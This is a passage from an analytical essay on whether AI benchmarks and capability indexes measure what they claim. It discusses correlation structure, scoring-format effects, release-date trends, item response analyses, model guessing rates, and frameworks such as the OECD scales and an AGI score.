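Now suppose the indicators have no shared fault, and all they have in common is capability, with a variance of 1.5. Any two of them still correlate at 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, but the average of ten now correlates with capability at √(1.5/1.6), or 0.97. The two lists would produce identical tables of correlations, so no statistical analysis of those tables could tell the lists apart. The same limit applies to the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac studied.

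In a third case, every indicator is as faulty as in the first, but no two have a fault in common:

| | One fault shared by all | Shared part is all capability | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two indicators | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One indicator's correlation with capability | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Average of three | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Average of ten | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
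| Average of an unlimited number | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three indicators with separate faults are as good as an unlimited number with the same fault. They also agree with one another less, so someone who tidies a list by removing the items that disagree with the rest may be removing the ones that would have corrected it. (An indicator can also disagree because it is useless, so disagreement alone is no reason to keep it.)

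To find a fault that several tests share, a tester has to vary whatever might cause it. If multiple-choice tests of reasoning correlate at 0.6 with one another but at only 0.4 with reasoning tests in other formats, the format probably accounts for the difference. Campbell and Fiske advised measuring each ability by several methods for this reason.

Testers can check for leaked questions more directly by comparing scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, has both. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publishing some of the questions had hardly inflated the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the weight in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. That gives some protection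 against leaks, but not against training on questions of the same style.

### Do tests with the same name agree?

In a study published in September 2026, Desai and colleagues looked for shared faults in a much larger collection of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 are meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 are meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four whose results seemed to depend on how the prompt asked for answers, leaving 48.

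If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For capabilities other than summarisation, Desai and colleagues found that tests with different labels often agreed as strongly as tests with the same label.

They also checked this with the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer receives a higher prediction than an incorrect one. Using separate levels improved the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning test and one knowledge test. Two tests of "reasoning" therefore differed at least as much as a reasoning test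 and a knowledge test did.

The method did find some differences, as it must to be useful. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it answers harmless ones. A model can do well on the first kind by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Using separate ability levels for these pairs improved the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing.

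Desai and colleagues caution that language models may have one dominant general ability that raises all their scores, and that they didn't remove its effect before comparing the labels. Reasoning and knowledge tests might therefore agree because they are poor tests that measure the same thing, or because models that improve at one also improve at the other. The study suggests subtracting the effect of general ability from every benchmark and checking whether the labels separate the scores that remain. Until someone does this, we can't conclude that the tests fail to measure reasoning. But a list with five reasoning tests and five knowledge tests clearly contains far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

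### Agreement that comes from the format

General ability is a less convincing explanation for another finding. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues asked whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two tests would agree. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers marked by a language model. In a regression that included both predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, marked by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted stronger agreement.

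For example, the multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. Similarly, a gender bias test and a racial bias test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender bias tests from different benchmarks, the reverse of what we would expect if the tests measured gender and racial bias.

We would expect these results if the format adds a shared fault F to the scores. For example, a language model used as a marker might give higher scores to a certain style on every test. Refusal tests with free answers commonly use a language model as the marker, so format and subject partly overlap in this sample, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. But the findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analysed models released before and after October 2024, so the findings don't depend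 on one generation of models.

BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but poor reasoning can also lower a model's score. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly. The test ranks models much as reasoning tests do, and its average correlation with those tests was 0.15 higher than with the other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

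AI companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A list that includes it appears to cover bias, but BBQ-accuracy may mostly be another test of reasoning. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a second bias test, models predict people's incomes from details such as race, sex and education, and score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse score. Rankings on this test correlated negatively with rankings on knowledge tests, and that correlation was stronger than the one with other bias tests.

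### Agreement that comes from release date

Scores on different tests can also agree because newer models do better on all of them. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of the agreement follows release date, using Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu counted each setting of a model, such as high or low reasoning effort, as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are meant to represent paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and two customer service simulations, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu calls these four "economic benchmarks" and asked whether they measure anything that the other eight don't.

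The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. To see how a date trend can contribute to such a figure, suppose that two tests correlate at r with each other and each correlates at d with release date. The correlation that remains among models of the same age is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r = 0.79 and d = 0.71, the result is 0.58. That value of d is about how closely the main factor in Zhu's data followed release date. If r were 0.50, the result would be close to zero, and a buyer choosing between this month's models would get nearly unrelated information from the two tests.

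Zhu fixed the following predictions, with their thresholds, before analysing the data:

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One factor accounts for more than 50% of the variation the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Met |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the differences in that factor | 50.5% | Met |
| Removing the date trend lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Missed |
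| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor found | Missed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index does | Error lower by 0.037 | Met with linear methods only |

Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The drop was 24.1 points when Zhu kept one configuration per model, and 16.5 points in a smaller group of models whose training compute was known. Release date probably explains a good part of the general factor, but we don't know how much. The date trend contains both C and F, because newer models are more capable and may also have had more practice at tests. Removing the trend would therefore also remove real differences in capability.

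The search for a separate economic factor failed for a different reason. Zhu accepted a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size would. In units where each benchmark contributes 1, the main factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12. The next one accounted for 0.91 and would have needed about 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but the rule fixed in advance gave no support for more than one. (The 74.5% also comes from this three-factor version, since a single factor would account for all the shared variation by definition.)

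For the last prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking but uncertain for τ²-Bench. Three factors also predicted most of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information they carry isn't limited to paid work.

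These results come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The outcome reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups. The tree methods made larger errors overall, which is a good reason to prefer the ridge result. But the plan had not specified which method would decide the matter, so the advantage of several factors is best regarded as small and provisional.

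The two tests seem to disagree about whether one number is enough because they use very different standards. A second dimension can improve predictions slightly and still be too small to distinguish from random data in a sample of 96. For a rough ranking, one index works nearly as well as the separate scores, but the separate scores are worth checking when the choice is between similar models.

### Zhu's two-test protocol

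Zhu proposes that anyone who introduces a benchmark for a supposedly distinct ability should run both kinds of test on it. For the structural test, the builder removes the release-date trend from the scores on every benchmark on the leaderboard, runs a factor analysis on what remains, and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.

In the predictive test, the builder hides the new benchmark's scores and predicts them from the rest of the leaderboard, once with a single average and once with several factors. The new benchmark passes if the factors predict better than the average by a margin whose 95% interval excludes zero. The builder must recalculate the factors without the models whose scores are to be predicted, or the answers leak into the predictions. Zhu recommends a linear method and asks builders to report tree-method results too.

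A benchmark that passes both tests counts as measuring something distinct. If it passes only the predictive test, a single average misses some of the information it shares with the other benchmarks, but it isn't a separate dimension. A benchmark that passes neither test is mostly another measure of general progress.

The protocol takes little work because it needs only scores and release dates that leaderboards already publish, and it would expose many redundant benchmarks. But like any analysis of agreement within a list, it can miss flaws that the benchmarks share. For example, several benchmarks with the same unusual scoring format could pass both tests because of the format. Zhu acknowledges that the tests don't show whether scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

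The evidence about economic benchmarks also has a narrower gap. When Zhu hid GDPval, the three other economic benchmarks were still among the predictors, and they could have made GDPval easy to predict. Hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test, but Zhu did not run it.

### Is the general factor only size?

Zhu modelled the date adjustment on an Oxford master's thesis that dealt with model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the results of 4,395 models on BBH, the collection of puzzles that *AI Cartography* summarises as an average of 49.1%. Kearns compared scores on 19 of BBH's 23 kinds of puzzle and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies", to 0.93, between two tasks that involve remembering the attributes of listed objects.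 The single percentage for BBH therefore covers some puzzles that are almost interchangeable and others that have little to do with each other.

Kearns then predicted each puzzle score from the model's parameter count and correlated the prediction errors. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so some of the agreement came from differences in model size, but three-quarters of it remained.

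An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation, and model size accounted for nearly half the variation in that factor. Kearns replaced this analysis with one in which model size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It produced three factors instead, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They seemed to correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a general factor.

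That conclusion goes further than the results allow. Kearns had also transformed the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, as Epoch does for its index. When the analysis used the same transformation without information about size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The assumed curve split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. So the number of abilities such an analysis finds can depend on how the analyst spaces the scores.

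Even if model size explained the whole factor, the factor could still be an ability. Older children do better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, and adjusting for age weakens the correlation between the two. The older children's advantage is still real, because children learn as they grow. Similarly, size may matter because larger models learn more. Adjusting for size is useful for comparing models of similar size, but it doesn't show whether general ability exists.

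Kearns also tested whether the new capabilities predict performance on puzzles left out of the analysis. They predicted it better than principal components, the method used by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, on 12 of 19 puzzle types, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64), so it is weak evidence for Kearns's model, though splitting one general score into several did not make the predictions worse.

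### What single questions measure

Analysts can go further and examine individual questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which that research institute released in September 2026, uses the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It extends the item response theory behind Epoch's index from one ability to several. With two abilities, the standard formula is

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

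θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels of the two abilities, d is the difficulty of the question, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question responds to each ability. Take a question with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 2. A model with levels of 2 and 0 has a 50% chance of success, and so does a model with levels of 0 and 2. A benchmark made up of such questions would give the two models the same score although they have opposite strengths.

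The analysts did not give the program any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which the analysts identified as safety and general reasoning, and most benchmarks aligned with the dimension they were meant to measure. BBQ scores were again more closely related to reasoning than to safety. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method and a different set of models, so the conclusion is now fairly secure.

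Some benchmarks turned out to contain several kinds of question. WildJailbreak has harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that resemble them, which it should answer. The harmful requests mostly measured safety, while the harmless ones mostly measured reasoning. If the benchmark had equal numbers of each, a model that handled 90% of the harmful requests and 60% of the harmless ones correctly would score 75%. A model with the reverse results would get the same score but comply with four times as many harmful requests.

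Averaging can even cancel information about ability. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological agents, and in this collection a model scores well when it refuses or fails to supply it. Models with stronger reasoning therefore tended to get lower WMDP scores. If someone averaged WMDP with a reasoning benchmark, a gain in reasoning would raise the reasoning score and lower the WMDP score, and the average might not change.

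Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis from scratch, which shows that the method is stable but not that language models have only two abilities. Six of the 16 benchmarks measure reasoning and the other ten come from a safety collection, so we would expect these two dimensions. An ability to manage a long project, for example, can't show up in the analysis if none of the questions requires it.

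### What one number can hide

Even with perfectly accurate scores, an index can hide something that matters to its readers. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and records how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 100% means that the model gave a wrong answer to all of them, and a rate of 0% means that it never did. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the firm's November results for GPT-6.2 provide these rates for leading models of autumn 2026, shown here with their scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index:

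| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 4% |

The first two models are about two points apart on the index, but one guesses more than five times as often as the other when it doesn't have the right answer. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, a model with a guessing rate of 4% would give 12 wrong answers, and one with a rate of 59% would give 177. A user who can't check the answers would find the second model far less useful, although both give the same number of correct answers.

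The index includes guessing, but avoiding wrong answers counts for only 5% of the total. If that part of the index is 100 minus the guessing rate, cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points. The guessing rate can also change independently of knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

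The choice of tests also affects which models appear equal. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the firm's index. Four weeks later, the firm introduced version 5, with two new tests, three revised ones and new weights. On that version, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50, at the same effort settings as before. A reader of the headline numbers could have mistaken the change in the index for OpenAI moving ahead in October.

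Giving the guessing rate more weight would not solve the problem, because a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. It presumably declines most questions it can't answer, which may be a great many. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the relevant questions at medium effort and 11% at high.

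Artificial Analysis combines knowledge and caution in a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. So the model with the best combined score also often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and it leads because it knows more and has to guess less.

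Fable's profile may well be the best available for someone who asks a wide range of factual questions and can tolerate some errors. A hospital that wants a model to say when it doesn't know could instead set a maximum guessing rate and choose the most knowledgeable model below it. A weighted average can't replace such a limit, because enough extra knowledge can always offset more guessing in the average.

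## How to validate a list against the capability it claims to track

Correlations between scores cannot show whether a list measures an ability or a fault its tests share. That takes evidence beyond the scores, such as experiments on the tests and results from real work. Psychologists use the term "validation" for collecting this evidence and weighing it against a stated claim. Validation matters to regulators as well as buyers. Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which brings its developer extra obligations.

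### What most benchmarks lack

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, gives a good picture of current practice. The researchers used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 522. Then 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

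Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Even a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If two models score 80% and 76% on 200 questions and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so the gap could easily be luck. Readers who see only the two percentages get no warning of this.

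The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement after correction for chance was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and try them out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems:

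| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | States that it uses arithmetic problems to probe informal reasoning, but doesn't separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that ability | Its makers gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Choose representative items | Writers worked from varied examples, but did not reword questions to see whether answers changed |
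| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no private questions, and models do worse on fresh questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Reports repeated runs and their spread |
| Analyse the errors | Has no such analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with other mathematics sets, but says little about reasoning in general |

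They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Reusing exam questions can cause a similar problem. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

### Three accounts of validity

The advice to justify a benchmark's validity doesn't specify what a good justification contains. Freiesleben compares three answers from psychology and defends Cronbach and Meehl's.

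Under the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. To show that a benchmark measures planning, a tester might look for the parts of a neural network that do the planning, disable them, and check that planning scores fall while other scores hold steady. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. Researchers have traced mechanisms for narrow behaviour such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to reason rather than just behave as if it did.

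However, the causal account handles one problem better than the other two. A list of tests with a shared fault can produce exactly the same correlations as a list without one, which is a good reason to accept Borsboom's remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". An experiment can distinguish the two lists because a tester can change the suspected fault and leave everything else alone. Du and colleagues did this when they added blank spaces to a problem and found that accuracy fell. Testers can use such methods without taking a view on what exists inside a model.

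Freiesleben prefers the nomological (law-based) account, in which an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. The tester has to write down this network of relations before building any test. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows a network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. In that network, reasoning is made up of tasks such as solving syllogisms and continuing sequences. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but not necessarily high emotional intelligence. The tester builds a benchmark for each task, combines the results into a weighted score for each ability, and checks whether the scores of many models correlate as the network predicts. This is easier with models than with people because the same model can take any number of tests.

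If the correlations don't match, either the benchmarks are poor or the theory doesn't fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are only beginning to design them rigorously. This is sensible, but a tester who always blamed the benchmarks might never conclude that a theory of human minds doesn't fit language models. It would help to decide in advance which results would count against the theory.

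Messick and Kane's inferential account starts from the use of a score. The tester sets out every step from the score to the conclusion and supports each one. Reuel's example is Claude Opus 4.5's 87% on GPQA, which Anthropic presented as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Readers might conclude from the same score that the model can write a research paper or that it can help with school homework, which are very different claims. Reuel doubts even Anthropic's claim, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in only three sciences.

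Evidence for each step of an argument may still not be enough to support its conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with an invented case from legal research. One study shows that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts well. Another shows that a law firm gets good memos when its lawyers review the output of a search tool built on that model. Both studies could be sound, but the firm's result would not depend on the benchmark result or extend it, because the firm tested a different system on different work. To find such mismatches, Reynolds compares what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and in what period.

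A gap between an indicator and the capability it claims to track can mislead customers. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented answers because the tools drew on retrieved documents. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

Freiesleben objects that the inferential account does little to define reasoning. Reynolds replies that it isn't meant to, and that even a perfect definition of legal reasoning would not show that lawyers catch a tool's mistakes. The right approach depends on the ability being tested. People can largely observe whether an agent has finished a software project, so the main task there is to support each step in the inference from the score to that ability. Nobody can observe reasoning in that way, so a tester needs something like Freiesleben's network to define it.

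### Validating a small list

A hypothetical list has three items: a needle score, an AI code share, and a score on a benchmark of small software repairs. Its publisher says that together they track AI's ability to finish a month-long software project. A tester could check this claim by combining Bean and colleagues' advice with the three accounts.

The tester first defines the capability precisely enough that the claim could be shown to be false. For example, "a month-long project" might mean work that would take an experienced engineer 160 hours, starts from a client's brief, and produces a program that the client accepts and that then runs for three months without a serious fault. The tester also states the intended use. Deciding whether a firm can give such projects to an agent without supervision requires much more evidence than ranking a few agents.

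The project involves finding out what the client wants, designing the program, writing it, testing and repairing it, remembering decisions for weeks, and adapting when the client changes their mind. The repair benchmark covers some of the writing and repairing. The needle score is partly relevant to memory, but only for text that a model receives all at once. The AI code share covers none of the parts, because it reflects how a company's staff use AI. Nothing on the list covers design or dealing with the client. A failure in any part could ruin the project, so the tester marks the parts the list doesn't cover as gaps and does not let a high average hide them.

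The length of the project leaves another gap. If it consists of 80 two-hour pieces, and failures are independent and permanent, then an agent with an even chance of finishing must succeed at each piece with probability

0.5^(1/80) ≈ 0.991

A benchmark with a few hundred short tasks could hardly distinguish 99.1% from 98%, and at 98% the chance would be only about 20%. Real agents can correct their mistakes, so they may need much less than 99.1%. But then the firm needs to know how well an agent notices and repairs its own errors over several weeks, and none of the three items measures that.

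The tester can look for shortcuts by giving each test to something that lacks the ability. An ordinary keyword search would pass a plain needle test. An agent that does nothing should fail the repair benchmark, but the tester has to check. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which such agents passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. For the AI code share, the tester can look for months in which a company set its staff a new target but did not adopt a new model. If the share rose in those months, it can rise without any gain in ability.

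Next, the tester fixes and publishes the test conditions, including the model version, its tools, its time and budget, the number of attempts, and who or what marks the work. If another AI plays the client, which AI it is matters too. Caban reports a study of simulated shop customers in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A company can't fix test conditions for the share of its code written by AI, but it can say what it counts and count it the same way each time.

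The tester then checks whether measures of the same part of the capability agree with one another and differ from measures of other parts. Desai and colleagues' comparison of labels and Zhu's two-test protocol are two ways to do this. The invented list is too weak for either, because only one of its benchmarks has useful scores to compare across the leading models, which leaves no second measure to check it against. Those models all score close to 100% on the needle test, so their scores vary too little to correlate much with anything. The AI code share is measured for a whole company, which may use several models, so it doesn't give a score for each model.

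Even if the items did agree, the firm would need an outside criterion. It could have agents redo 40 of its unpublished past projects, each of which took an engineer about a month. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing who had done the work. They should also judge some of the engineers' original programs, because METR found that maintainers also reject a good deal of accepted human code. In HELMET, Yen and colleagues did a similar check on needle tests, but used more realistic tests as the criterion. *Position*, by Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps in the benchmarks' validity.

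Before the agents start, the tester writes down a prediction, for example that agents scoring above 80% on the repair benchmark will finish at least half of the projects, and agents scoring below 60% will finish fewer than one in ten. Suppose an agent that scored 85% then finishes 12 of the 40 projects. Its success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the prediction has failed for that agent. Without a written prediction, the publisher could have called 30% an encouraging result.

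Once developers start trying to score well on the list, the tester has to repeat the study with new agents. Suppose agents with a benchmark score of 70% finished 20% of the projects at first, but newer agents with the same score finish only 8%. The old conversion now overstates what agents can do, so the firm should stop using it. The tester should also set rules in advance for retiring items, for example when the five best models' scores are too close to tell apart or when scores no longer predict finished projects. Running old and new items together for a few months keeps a change of test from looking like a change in ability.

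| Item | Where it fails | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needle score | Coverage, shortcuts, agreement with other items | Keep it as a quick check, and add a test in which agents must act on decisions they made days earlier |
| AI code share | Coverage, pressure from targets, agreement with other items | Replace it with the number of changes that agents complete alone, weighted by the time a person would need |
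| Repair benchmark | Coverage, prediction of finished projects | Keep it, and add longer tasks that maintainers judge |
| Missing parts | No item covers design or the client | Add projects with a client who answers questions and changes one requirement halfway through |

### The OECD's nine scales

Two published lists follow the advice to define the ability before choosing the measures. One comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Its indicators rate AI on nine scales of human ability: language; creativity; problem solving; critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; dealing with people; seeing; handling objects; and robotics.

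Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieval by Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. According to OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts use benchmarks, competitions and studies of particular systems where they can, and their own judgement where no good test exists. A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

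The OECD does not weight its nine scales or combine them into a total. It suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine could define human-level general intelligence, so strength in language could not make up for weakness in vision. This requirement suits a component list. The list is also very broad and includes physical skills that most AI indexes leave out.

Long-term memory shares a scale with knowledge and learning. AI reaches a level only if it can do everything up to that level, so a system that can't keep learning should get a low rating however many facts it knows. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell which of the three caused it.

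The ratings also describe the state of the art in general. The OECD warns that a particular system may lack some of the abilities at its level, so a rating is little help to someone choosing a product. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a level 3 on one is hard to compare with a level 3 on another. The OECD acknowledges this and calls the indicators a beta version.

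The age of the ratings is a more urgent problem. The experts settled them in November 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents. The OECD planned to make its first regular update in early 2026 and to develop new tests for poorly covered levels in 2027.

The OECD has also compared the nine abilities with the requirements of different occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a small gap means an occupation is more exposed to current AI, but the OECD does not treat this as a forecast of job losses. Researchers could test the comparison as a forecast by recording the gaps now and later measuring how much of each occupation's work AI had taken over.

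### The AGI score

The other list gives a single percentage. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and makes each worth 10% of the total. The table shows its results for two models, along with a different set of weights that *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes as an illustration.

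| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
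| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **100%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for developers to train for particular items. But two graders can give the same model different scores, so anyone comparing models needs to know how closely the graders agree.

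GPT-5 scored zero on storage, the ability to learn something and keep it, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider using long context windows and search tools in place of memory a workaround that can make a system look more general than it is. *A bad definition of AGI* objects that the zero was unsurprising because the test's designers switched off external tools, and that a real AGI might rely on such tools.

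The objection is a good one for a firm with a month-long project, because the firm would be using the whole system, including its notes and search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues' paper gives a reason to distrust such workarounds, which is that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail when work requires days or weeks of accumulated information. Testers can check this prediction by running the same long projects with the tools on and off. Reynolds suggests another useful test, which is to teach a system something, close the session and test it again a day later.

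Hendrycks and colleagues say that the equal weights are a choice. Reynolds argues that they undervalue memory storage, because a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. Yet Reynolds's own weights, which draw mainly on research into human intelligence, give storage only 7%. Applying them to the table raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. Making a memory failure count for more requires changing how the scores combine, because under any fixed weights a model can make up for it with higher scores elsewhere.

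Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with a family of averages that penalise unevenness:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30, and the average at p = −1 is 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the definition, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

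This is a fair way to show that both models have serious gaps, but the number is unstable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. If the model had scored 1% on storage instead of zero, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, though remembering one fact in a hundred would hardly improve its work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Their remedy is simpler, which is to publish all ten scores along with the total.

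The ten abilities also may not be the right ones for machines. Psychologists derived them from how abilities vary together in people. GPT-5's scores of 7 for reasoning, 4 for working memory and 0 for storage would be strange in a person, and two models are far too few to show how these abilities vary together in AI. Freiesleben adds that testers can't simply give models established human tests, because the questions may be in the models' training data.

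Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several kinds of definition of AGI and finds that the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another. The claim that current AI is already AGI, because it beats educated adults at many tasks, held up only under a definition based on task performance. Aguilera Briones was the only person who scored the definitions, so others need to repeat the comparison. But if rival definitions measure different things, even perfect tests won't settle which one a law or contract should use.

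Both lists are much stronger on coverage than on outside criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so the software firm could not use a rise from 57% to 80% to work out how many more projects an agent could finish.

### Can validation keep up?

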